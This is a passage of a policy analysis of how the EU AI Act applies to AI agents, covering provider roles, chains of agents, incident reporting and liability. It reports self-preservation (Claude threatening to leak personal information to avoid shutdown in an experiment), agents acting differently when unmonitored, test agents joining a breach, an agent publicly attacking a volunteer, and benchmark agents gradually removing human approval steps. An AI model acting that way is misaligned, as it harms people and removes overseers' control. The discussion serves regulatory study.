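The first part of the test is open to a reasonable legal objection. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider that says nothing about lending has arguably not specified it. The Act already has a term for foreseeable uses that the provider did not intend, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the Commission describes such misuse as outside the intended purpose. A provider could argue that the draft treats this misuse as part of the intended purpose. The Commission's best reply is that the legal definition includes promotional materials, so a company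 that advertises help with any business task has specified a very broad purpose that includes lending.

DLA Piper (2026) says the draft "may set a high bar" because many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. These providers would have to change how they sell their products, as well as their terms of service.

The test could still change. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. There was no sign of a final version in early December. The final version will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably start from it when they check a provider's classification.

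### When the customer becomes the provider

Suppose the lender buys the third assistant, whose provider has properly excluded credit decisions, and sets it up to assess loan applicants anyway. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
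- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The lender has done the third, so it is now responsible for the conformity assessment, the logs and the accuracy of a subscription product whose workings it can't see.

In principle, the original provider has to help the new provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus specified that this help must include enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, information about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. However, none of this applies if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

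Under the draft guidelines, this exception means that the duty to cooperate offers little to customers of general-purpose assistants. A provider of such an assistant must clearly exclude high-risk uses to stay out of the high-risk tier, and a clear exclusion will usually release it from the duty. If it excludes nothing, its assistant is already high-risk, and the lender is only a deployer. The duty therefore matters mainly for narrower products, such as a tool for ranking sales leads that a bank adapts to rank borrowers. A lender using a general-purpose assistant may still be able to get some documentation from the provider of the underlying model.

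The lender's position depends heavily on its supplier's documents. With the first assistant, which excludes no uses, the lender would have a deployer's duties and the supplier would be responsible for the rest. With the third, the lender would have the provider's duties and probably no help from the supplier. A well-advised lender would instead buy a system made for credit assessment, which is a sensible outcome. A lender that didn't read the documents might not know that it had become a provider.

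It is also unclear when a customer has changed a system's purpose. A standing instruction to assess every applicant clearly does so, but one employee might paste 40 applications into the assistant against company policy. The lender could call this misuse by an individual, and the assistant's provider could point to its exclusion. A system that nobody had prepared for the task might then have assessed the applicants. The Commission is writing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could say how regular or deliberate a new use must be to change a system's purpose.

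In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that the problem is more basic, because a fixed intended purpose can't describe a system that works out its own steps. They also argue that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds when a deployer adds tools to a model. In their example, a deployer takes an open-weight model, puts it in a program that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. They find that the Act has no clear framework for deciding who is liable for what happens next.

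They overstate both points. The lender can't predict which websites its assistant will consult about an applicant, but it knows the assistant's purpose is to assess credit. And a company that builds a system from a model and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, so the deployer they describe would probably be one. Their criticism is stronger when the agent itself takes on a new kind of task. Suppose the shop agent decides to advertise for a weekend helper and ranks the replies, or starts letting some customers pay next month and refuses others after looking at their payment history. Recruitment and credit assessment are both in Annex III, but the provider excluded them and the shop's owner never asked for them. If the owner finds out and lets the agent continue, there is a fair argument that the owner has changed the agent's purpose, but until then Article 25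 doesn't apply to anyone.

### Whether an assistant would refuse

A provider could support its written exclusion by training the assistant to refuse prohibited tasks. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. The benchmark, which has 157 scenarios including 22 harmless controls, tests whether office agents do something harmful when a user leads up to it gradually. In a typical scenario, a simulated colleague first asks for ordinary work on files, such as a summary or a small correction, and later asks for a change that makes something unsafe. The agent can list, read and write files. It fails only if a file ends up in the unsafe state, regardless of its reply.

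Nine models made the unsafe change in 44.4 per cent of the scored cases. Rates ranged from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The average was 93.3 per cent in scenarios about loss of control, where the unsafe change might remove the requirement for a person to approve an AI model's release. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed the significance of such changes because they looked like routine administration. The study ran each scenario once per model in a simple simulated office, and several of the models were small and cheap. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest assistants would behave, but any agent that has to be helpful over a long conversation could plausibly have the same weakness.

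A lender's request could develop in the same way. An employee might ask the assistant to copy applicants' details into a spreadsheet, then calculate each person's debts as a share of income, then sort the list, and finally write polite rejections to the bottom 100. Each request looks like office work, but together they amount to a credit assessment. The benchmark didn't test this sequence, and an assistant might spot it, but a provider would be unwise to rely only on the assistant to refuse.

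Restrictions in the surrounding software can be more dependable, but they have drawbacks. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in a different agent program, its rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent. But it also rarely made the harmless changes that users asked for, so much of the apparent gain in safety came from doing less work. Similarly, an assistant that blocked every spreadsheet containing incomes would shut out many accountants as well as lenders.

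Bisconti and colleagues also conclude that when an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, the provider's high-risk duties fall on the company that made the agent. They reason that a product sold as a general assistant seems to include every use that its documents don't consistently forbid, and that human involvement can't change a system's purpose.

The first step is a fair reading of the draft, and the conclusion is right for an assistant whose provider has excluded nothing. It doesn't hold for all assistants, because the argument leaves out Article 25, under which a customer can become an assistant's provider by giving it a high-risk purpose. The second step also misapplies the draft. The Commission says there that a company can't lower a system's tier by having people supervise it. That doesn't rule out a customer giving a system a new purpose, and the Commission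 expressly states in the draft's general principles that a customer can do so.

Bisconti and colleagues go further and suggest that the draft guidelines could make all general-purpose models high-risk, because the draft treats AI systems that act together as one. But it treats agents this way only if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, so an assistant that orders snacks through three other agents would not be high-risk. Bisconti and colleagues rightly caution that the guidelines are a draft and not binding.

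### Too few assistants in the tier, or too many

The rules could miss serious uses. Under the draft, a provider can keep a very capable assistant out of the high-risk tier by carefully excluding high-risk uses in its documents. The provider then has no duty under the high-risk rules to monitor how customers use the assistant, and a customer who ignores the exclusion has little reason to tell anyone. A rejected borrower may never learn that a general-purpose assistant made the assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that systems with a large effect on people could escape the Act's core duties in this way.

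Some important uses are also missing from Annex III, such as that of the agent with €10 million to spend. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions through a delegated act. This would work for a clearly defined use, such as managing people's savings. It would be harder to add "acting autonomously with access to payments", because the list is based on what systems are for rather than how they work. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and others, discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its advice.

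Treating every assistant as high-risk would be the opposite failure. A provider that excluded no uses would in effect have to show that its product was fit for grading exams, assessing asylum claims and supporting judges, as well as lending and recruitment. Each use needs its own test data and measure of accuracy. Even a large company might not manage this for a product that changes every few weeks, and a small one could not. Most customers would gain nothing from the work, because they only want help with e-mails and travel bookings.

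Providers are unlikely to accept that burden when they can avoid it by rewriting their documents. If the draft survives, its main effect will probably be better exclusions, with few general-purpose assistants entering the tier. This would still be an improvement, because companies would have to stop advertising "AI loan officers" that their own terms prohibit, and lenders would get a clear warning.

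But it would also move the work to customers, who are less able to do it. If the assistant has 2 million business customers and one in a thousand uses it for lending or recruitment, 2,000 customers would become providers. Each would have to assess the same software, most of them without access to its technical documentation. It would be far cheaper for the company that built the assistant to assess it once for each use and sell the assessed version as a separate product.

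Underinclusion seems the more likely failure, because providers control the documents that decide the question and have a strong interest in staying out of the tier. The Commission could reduce it without bringing every assistant into the tier by asking providers for evidence that an exclusion works in practice. A provider might have to make its assistant decline obvious requests to score borrowers, and might have to act when it learns that a customer regularly uses the assistant for this. The provider shouldn't have to read every conversation to find out, since that would mean monitoring millions of people's private messages to catch a few lenders. The final guidelines could include such a condition. Restoring the duty to help customers who become providers would be harder, because the exception is in the Act itself and only the legislators can remove it.

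## Several agents working in a chain

Agents from different companies can cause a loss together even when each one works as its provider intended. For example, a bakery chain might use a purchasing agent to buy fresh butter. A wholesaler's sales agent takes the orders, and a payment company's agent pays the invoices. Three firms built the agents, each on a different lab's model.

At 9:00 one morning, the purchasing agent orders butter for €4,000. The sales agent confirms an order only when it sees the payment, and the payment agent pays once an hour. After ten minutes without an answer, the purchasing agent infers that its order has failed and places it again. By 9:50 it has ordered six times. The sales agent interprets this as a rush of demand and raises its price by 5 per cent with each order. Every invoice matches an order, so at 10:00 the payment agent pays all six:

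€4,000 × (1 + 1.05 + 1.05^2 + 1.05^3 + 1.05^4 + 1.05^5) = €27,208

The bakery has spent €23,208 on butter that will spoil before it can use it. The purchasing agent would have ordered only once if the supplier had answered within a minute. The sales agent's rule protects the wholesaler from buyers who don't pay, and the payment agent paid only invoices that matched real orders.

### Who knew what

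The table lists everyone involved in the butter orders.

| Actor | Role under the Act | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI labs | Providers of GPAI models | How their models behave in their own tests | Training and safeguards in the model |
| Maker of the purchasing agent | Provider of an AI system | The agent's tools and instructions | When the agent repeats an order |
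| Bakery chain | Deployer | How much butter it needs | Spending limits, and whether to use the agent |
| Maker of the sales agent | Provider of an AI system | The rules for prices and confirmations | Those rules |
| Wholesaler | Deployer | Its stock, and that six orders arrived | Limits on price rises |
| Payment company | Provider and deployer | Six invoices that match six orders | The payment schedule and any checks for duplicates |
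| Messaging service that carries the orders | None | When each message arrived | Delivery of the messages |

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", an idea that Helen Nissenbaum applied to computer systems in 1996. Responsibility, knowledge and control are spread so widely that nobody has a complete view of the risk. The lab that built the purchasing agent's model couldn't foresee that it would deal with a supplier that waits an hour for payment. The agent's maker chose the tools, but it can't look inside the model to see why it treats silence as failure. The bakery sees only the six invoices.

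Companies that supply an agent's tools, such as the messaging service, are neither model providers nor system providers. Gardhouse and colleagues think this may be the hardest part of the problem, because tools largely determine what an agent can do.

Even so, a company can sometimes prevent a loss without understanding the whole chain. If the bakery had set a daily limit of €5,000 on butter, the second order would not have gone through. The maker of the purchasing agent could have designed it to number the order and reuse that number with each new attempt, so that the sales agent could recognise the repeats. But order numbers help only if both makers use them in the same way, which the Act doesn't require.

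Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. Pooling could reveal that the same two agents keep clashing at hundreds of businesses, but it would be too slow to stop a loss that builds up in 50 minutes.

### What a lab must pass on

Article 53(1)(b) requires a lab to provide documentation to companies that intend to build its model into their systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes:

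- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can be part of;
- the acceptable-use policy;
- how the model can interact with outside hardware and software;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the type and origin of the training data.

A lab that has signed the Code's transparency chapter must also answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days.

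The maker of the purchasing agent would most need to know what the model does when a tool fails to respond. Annex XII doesn't mention this. A lab that knew its model tended to repeat unanswered requests should probably disclose this as a limitation, but a lab that had never tested for it would have nothing to disclose. Annex XII doesn't list evaluation results either, because they go in the documentation for the AI Office. The lab can also withhold trade secrets.

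The bakery receives nothing from the lab under Article 53(1)(b), because it is a deployer. The maker of the sales agent learns nothing about the model on the other side of the deal. The article also doesn't require anyone to tell the lab how its model behaved in use, so the lab might never hear what happened with the butter.

A stronger rule applies to high-risk systems. Article 25(4), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of GPAI models are not.

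This rule could cover a supplier like the messaging service, but not the other party to a sale, because the wholesaler's agent is not a component of the bakery's agent. It doesn't apply to the butter orders in any case, since buying ingredients is not a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt whether contracts can produce enough technical cooperation between companies, even if the AI Office writes model terms.

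### When linked agents count as one system

Suppose the wholesaler also sells on credit to self-employed bakers. It sets up the payment agent to collect each applicant's personal bank records, and the sales agent to score the applicant and approve or refuse credit. This is a high-risk use, like the consumer lending in the previous section, because the European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons in its draft classification guidelines. If the agents used only business data, they would fall outside this high-risk category.

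The payment agent might be exempt on its own because it only prepares the file. But the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and the exemptions for separate parts then no longer apply. The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk duties by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. It extends the principle to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. An agent that only booked a delivery after the credit decision could stay outside the combined system if it was genuinely separable.

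The two agents are worth assessing together because each could pass its own tests, yet together they could refuse most applicants who bank abroad, many of them recent immigrants. This could happen if the payment agent leaves a blank where it can't read a foreign bank's records and the sales agent scores a blank history as a poor one. A trial of the whole process with 50 foreign accounts would probably expose the problem.

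The draft's passage on linked systems doesn't settle who must run that trial. In this example the wholesaler probably must, because it gave the agents a new high-risk purpose and so became a provider under Article 25. It would need logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment covering both agents. If the maker of either agent replaced its underlying model, the wholesaler might have to assess the pair again.

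Nobody fits the role as well when agents find one another on an open market. With 20 purchasing agents, 20 sales agents and 10 payment agents, there are 4,000 possible chains, too many for any one company to test. The Commission's approach also depends on an intended purpose, and a chain that nobody planned doesn't clearly have one. The draft therefore probably misses many chains that form by themselves, though it works well for those that a company sets up.

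### Reporting an incident with several causes

The provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. This duty is separate from the one for providers of systemic-risk models, which applied in the Hugging Face case. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident:

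- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several countries;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for any other serious incident.

As under the Code, the first report can be incomplete. The provider must investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

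Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect on Annex III uses before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

The Commission published draft guidance on the duty to report serious incidents on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks after the Act's deadline. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists credit scoring that excludes certain categories of people among the draft's examples. If the wholesaler found in March 2028 that its agents had refused 180 of 200 bakers with foreign accounts, it would probably have 15 days to report this as the provider. If it were only the deployer, it would have to tell the provider within 24 hours, and would take over the provider's reporting duties if it got no answer.

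The butter loss would not be reportable, because none of those agents is high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, the draft's test for property damage is whether an asset can still serve its purpose and has lost more than 5 per cent of its purchase price. That test suits physical damage better than financial losses such as an overpaid invoice.

### The criticism of the draft guidance

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. It gives several counterexamples. Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another, and prices rose without explicit coordination. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems triggered one another and erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack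 in which state-linked attackers split the work into tasks that each looked innocent and gave them to its model Claude.

The criticism goes too far on causes. The draft accepts indirect causes. According to Freshfields, these cover harm that occurs through a "downstream process", if people used the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Another agent could be such a process. The payment agent's blank records would then count as a cause of the refusals, even though the sales agent made the decisions.

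It is more convincing on harm that builds up over many small events, and on who should report it. If two providers each see half of a problem, each may conclude that its own system worked properly and report nothing. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to mention interactions between AI systems explicitly, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. A smaller step would be to add a field to the reporting form for any other AI systems involved, which would help authorities match reports about the same incident.

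Even with better guidance, some of their examples would not be reportable. Annex III lists neither petrol pricing nor share trading, and the Commission can't use guidance to extend Article 73 to other systems. The Claude attack raises questions about model providers' duties, which this draft doesn't cover.

The Commission has not yet answered the criticism in final guidance. Latham & Watkins expected the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission another year to address chains of agents before Annex III providers need the guidance.

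### Agents that work together unasked

In the butter example, the agents clash by accident, but agents can also cooperate in ways nobody intended. About 700 of OpenAI's test agents did so when they joined the attack in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had all the logs and still needed more than a month to publish a full account. If the agents had belonged to three companies, investigators would have had to obtain three sets of logs and match them.

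Adding a supervisor agent is not a dependable solution. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent had one when it lost money at the Wall Street Journal.

The Code of Practice deals with these dangers at the level of the model. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, it lists collusion and coordination failures with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk. A lab that has signed the safety chapter must consider whether its model might secretly cooperate with other models or fail to work with them safely. If either could lead to a systemic risk such as loss of control, the lab must assess that risk and keep it at an acceptable level.

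The Code doesn't specifically require a lab to test its model alongside competitors' models, although the agents in a chain may well run on models from different labs. Its safeguards for large numbers of agents are optional. Ordinary commercial losses are far below the level of a systemic risk, but if 10,000 businesses each lost €23,208 in the same morning, the total would be about €232 million, which might qualify. A lab that tested only its own model would be unlikely to foresee this.

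### What victims can claim

The AI Act gives people no right to sue over a breach, so they depend on other laws. One is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not negligent.

The bakery chain couldn't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The bakery chain would have to rely on its contracts, which may limit what its suppliers owe. The self-employed bakers would probably need to claim under discrimination law.

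The directive is more useful when agents cause physical damage. Suppose a homeowner's shopping agent orders a charger for an electric bicycle without stating the battery's voltage, and a shop's sales agent supplies one for the most common voltage. The battery catches fire and causes €30,000 of damage to the garage. In deciding whether either agent was defective, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The maker of the shopping agent therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its agent worked well in isolation.

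The homeowner might struggle to prove which agent was at fault. The court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can also presume a defect or causal link that the homeowner has shown to be likely. It also presumes a defect if a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Claimants could use this last presumption against some high-risk systems, but neither agent here is high-risk.

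If both makers are liable, the homeowner can recover the full €30,000 from either one and leave them to divide the cost. But at least one of the products must be defective, so if the court decided that both agents had behaved reasonably and only the combination had failed, the homeowner would have no claim against either maker under the directive.

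## Whether a risk-based law suits autonomous agents: the arguments

Most people who have studied the question accept that the AI Act covers agents, but they disagree about whether its duties fall on the right companies at the right time. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of "regulatory fit" rather than scope. Part of the disagreement comes from the term "risk-based", which can describe several kinds of law.

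### What "risk-based" can mean

A law can measure risk by use, so that heavy duties apply to any AI system sold for a sensitive activity such as ranking job applicants, however simple the system is. It can also measure risk by capability. Heavy duties then apply to a model able to break into networks, even if its provider sells it for writing poems. A third option is to measure risk by observed conduct. Duties would increase when an agent did something worrying and decrease after a long safe record, much as a car insurer adjusts a premium.

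The Act already considers both use and capability. An AI system's use determines its tier, while a model's capability, with training compute as a rough measure, determines the duties that apply to it. Conduct has a smaller role. A serious incident can force a lab to reassess its model, and a national authority can investigate a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. But an assistant that had repeatedly lost its customers' money would still be in the lowest tier.

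Even the Act's prohibitions differ in how much they depend on a system's intended purpose. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) groups them by this difference. On its reading, the manipulation ban covers any system that can behave in the forbidden way, whatever its purpose. A provider breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work only if it supplied the system for that use. For live facial recognition by the police, only the use itself is forbidden. The paper's reading of the manipulation ban seems too broad, because almost any fluent assistant can manipulate people, and the Act also requires significant harm or its likelihood. But the grouping shows that legislators could write rules for AI systems without relying on intended purpose.

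Gardhouse and colleagues explain that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI instead place duties mainly on large developers. This avoids having to classify each product, but it leaves out small companies with very capable agents.

### The main positions

The European Commission considers the existing law sufficient. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson, asked about this, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission can point to broad definitions, duties that cover a model's whole life, and the power to remove a model from the market. These powers exist now, while a new law would take years to negotiate. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

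Brando Benifei thinks the AI Office has the necessary powers but needs more backing to use them. He also wants clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, is more critical. He finds enforcement "not on the level" he would like and thinks the Commission has neglected liability (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

In its June 2025 report on agents, The Future Society relied on both layers of the Act. As the report's co-author summarises the approach in a talk (Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*), labs, system providers and deployers would each do part of the work. To identify risks, for example, the lab would map the general ways harm could arise, the system provider would work out specific scenarios, and the deployer might only fill in a form. Labs would carry the most responsibility because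 they have the most money and expertise. However, The Future Society wrote that the technical standards then in preparation would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues).

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt make the broader criticism that the Act regulates models and systems as separate technical objects and assumes a known company can identify the risks of each before release. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can all change after release. A customer can therefore make an agent much more dangerous without increasing anyone's duties. Oueslati also co-wrote The Future Society's report, so the two works are better read as one increasingly critical line of research than as independent assessments.

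Others think the Act is already too burdensome. Meta made a similar complaint about the Code of Practice, and EU legislators cited costs when they postponed the high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus. The US government opposes international AI regulation because it fears harm to innovation. The main argument for this position is that duties nobody yet knows how to meet delay useful products and favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The critics won a delay, but *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Hogan Lovells, observed that the Act's "overall risk-based structure remains intact".

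### Whether intended use can measure an agent's risk

One good reason to regulate by use is that a rejected applicant loses the same job whether an agent or a simple scoring program made the mistake. Hacker and Holweg find that in recruitment and some financial services, the risks of agents "mirror those of non-agentic AI". An authority can also check a product's stated purpose before anyone suffers harm, and categories based on use don't go out of date whenever developers change their designs. Nannini and colleagues see the absence of agents from the Act as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems rather than particular architectures. The recruitment example supports this view, because the Act's duties largely suit the agent even though legislators hadn't planned for agents.

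Osmond and Jego's objection that agents work out their own steps is strongest when an agent with an innocent purpose takes harmful steps. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industry, and access to a simulated company's e-mails. When it learned that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. Gardhouse and Oueslati report a real incident from February 2026, in which an agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The Act does not list promoting industry or contributing software as a high-risk use.

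Developers can't predict an agent's every step, but they can limit in advance what it is able to do. An agent without access to e-mail, for example, can't send a threatening message. An agent's risk therefore depends on its permissions as well as its use. The Act's tiers are based only on use, so the snack-shop agent and the agent with €10 million to spend are in the same tier.

Sorting by use can also be difficult in practice. In 2023, the appliedAI Initiative asked experts to classify 106 uses of AI under the draft Act, and they couldn't definitively classify nearly 40 per cent. The legislators changed the text afterwards, so the figure may be lower now. But Gardhouse and colleagues, who cite this study, give examples that are still unclear, such as an agent that trains a company's own staff, which would be high-risk if it counted as part of a vocational training institution.

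Hacker and Holweg argue that a general-purpose assistant is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends a high-risk use. Otherwise, they say, the Article 25 rule on customers who give a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose would be redundant. This is a sound argument against treating every assistant as high-risk. It is weaker against the Commission's draft guidelines, which appeared a month later, because the rule would still apply to customers who put an assistant to high-risk uses that its provider had properly excluded.

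Intended use is therefore a good basis for deciding that an agent needs strict rules, but a poor basis for deciding that it doesn't.

### Whether an assessment can stay valid after release

The Act's defenders can point out that it relies on more than a single test, since providers of high-risk systems and labs that follow the Code have continuing duties. An assessment before release also has the advantage over later checks of happening before anyone has been harmed.

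Gardhouse and colleagues reply that a report can be accurate when a provider files it and still leave out the most important effects of an agent in use. One reason is that agents' abilities are uneven, so good results in one office may not carry over to another, as Anthropic's vending machines showed. Research also indicates that agents may follow instructions when they expect to be monitored but behave differently when they don't.

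Small samples are a problem even for an agent that never changes. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.997^1000 = 0.05

The provider therefore can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a serious failure rate of almost 0.3 per cent. If customers gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, that could mean almost 300 serious failures daily. To rule out more than three a day with the same confidence, the provider would need about 100,000 trials without a serious failure.

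The recruitment agent shows how a provider can deal with later changes by saving weekly copies and repeating a fixed test. The critics have a better example in the customer-service agent, which nobody had to reassess after it gained memory and access to payments. The important difference is that providers of high-risk systems have a duty to repeat the assessment, while providers of most other agents do not.

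Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a deployer's duty to follow the instructions clearly includes setting up complex oversight. Their doubt seems justified for vague instructions, but less so for precise ones. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, an employer that switches off the approval step is plainly breaking them.

### Whether duties on the model can fill the gaps

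One lab's model can be part of thousands of agents, so fixing a fault in the model may be far cheaper than fixing it in each product. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this for some risks. For example, a lab can stop its model from revealing sensitive training data more reliably than thousands of software firms can with their own filters. Hacker and Holweg add that an agent's abilities come mostly from its model. They suggest that a firm whose agent adds serious new risks might become a model provider, though they acknowledge that this will remain unclear until the EU's Court of Justice rules.

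The Hugging Face breach gives this view some support. Rules on recruitment and chatbot labels had no bearing on agents in a cyber test. The relevant duties, on loss of control, security and incident reporting, all concerned models, although how far they applied before release remains disputed.

Hacker and Holweg also give reasons why these duties may not be enough: the software around a model can create risks that the model's provider never assessed, and the model may be too small for the strictest rules. For instance, the 70-billion-parameter model from the fine-tuning section is below the systemic-risk threshold. If a firm used it to build an agent that installs security updates on personal computers, Article 55 would not apply to the model, and Hacker and Holweg find no high-risk category for such an agent. Osmond and Jego similarly argue that a smaller, older model that can change a live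 database may do a lot of damage, while a huge model that only writes text can't act on anything.

Model duties helped even less with the butter orders, where each agent worked as its provider intended. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren finds the Code more helpful. The brief describes the Code's techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents as required, but they are optional.

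Duties on model providers can therefore do a lot to address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, but little to address ordinary losses, because Article 55 concerns only systemic risks. Other EU laws cover some of what remains. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will impose its main security requirements on products with digital elements, which can include agents. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess risks from ChatGPT's design and use. But neither law is aimed at repeated orders that are each valid on their own.

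### Whether the fault is in the law or in its application

If Benifei is right, better staffing would solve much of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues report that base pay for senior technical staff is between $52,000 and $109,000 at the AI Office, between $126,000 and $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, and between $200,000 and $340,000 at METR. METR had 30 staff for a much narrower job than the AI Office's. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, more than twice its size in autumn 2026. The UK institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear how the AI Office will get computing power for its own tests.

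Gardhouse and Oueslati would also start within the existing law, through technical standards and guidance from the AI Office. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research problems, suggests why this may be difficult. It finds that regulation exists but accountability is still hard, because existing duties belong to particular roles and sectors, which don't match the way an agent's work passes between companies. Guidance can help companies fit into these roles, but it can't create a role for a messaging service that has none.

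The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group don't fully share its confidence. In a joint statement in November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They still recommend enforcing the AI Act fully and keeping a proportionate, risk-based approach, but they also want the EU to build its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

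Critics who find the Act too heavy can argue that legislators caused the gap between law and practice by demanding too much too early. The missed deadline for standards supports their point about timing, but it doesn't show that the duties are wrong. Their argument about cost is strongest for small firms, while the best-known incidents of 2026 happened at some of the world's richest AI companies. The EU could reduce paperwork for small firms and still be strict with those companies.

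The cases suggest that both the law and its application need improvement. Guidance could settle when a provider's exclusion of high-risk uses counts, and a larger AI Office could have tested the sandboxes of more labs by now. But guidance can't reliably extend the Act to a prototype that will never reach the market. It also can't give the lender the help that Article 25 denies it, or create a duty to test a low-tier purchasing agent.

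### The proposed changes

The Commission could make some of the proposed changes alone. For others, it would have to propose legislation to the Parliament and the Council.

| Proposed change | What the Commission could do alone | What would need new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on agents | Issue it, and seek changes to the Code | Nothing |
| An added high-risk category | Add uses within Annex III's eight areas | Add a new area, or a category based on autonomy |
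| Thresholds based on autonomy | Add measures of autonomy for models, and revise the one-third rule | Set thresholds for AI systems |
| Continuous monitoring and agent identifiers | Give guidance for high-risk systems, and seek stronger commitments in the Code | Impose a duty on all agents |
| Approval before release | Require outside assessment for more Annex III uses | Require approval for frontier models or low-tier agents |
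| Stricter liability | Only propose it | All of it |

Guidance would take the fewest resources of any change, mainly staff time, including time to keep it up to date. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain which uses of its model in agents a lab must foresee, what adequate protection against loss of control looks like, and who must deal with risks that arise only when agents interact. Hacker and Holweg would set minimum intervals for human review of high-risk agents and require a record of each review. The employer in the recruitment case would then know whether reviewing a weekly sample was enough. Guidance would do little for the bakery, because it could explain existing duties but not add new ones.

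A new high-risk category could cover the agent with €10 million to spend. The Commission can't add company purchasing on its own, because Article 7 only lets it add uses in areas already listed in Annex III. When deciding whether to add a use, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and how easily people can reverse the result. The advisers' statement also calls for stronger testing of "highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". But if legislators classed as high-risk every agent that can pay for things, the snack shop's agent would need a conformity assessment. They could limit the category to agents that can spend more than, say, €100,000 a year without approval. The rule would have to count linked agents together, or companies could avoid the limit by splitting a budget between several agents.

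Hacker and Holweg consider a different category, for general-purpose agents. The company that assembled such an agent would have duties similar to those of a model provider, so the maker of the security-update agent would be covered. They see "no major urgency" for the category, partly because the new duties could duplicate those on models and burden small firms. They wrote in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The breach doesn't clearly prove them wrong, because a category for agents on the market might not have covered agents in an internal test.

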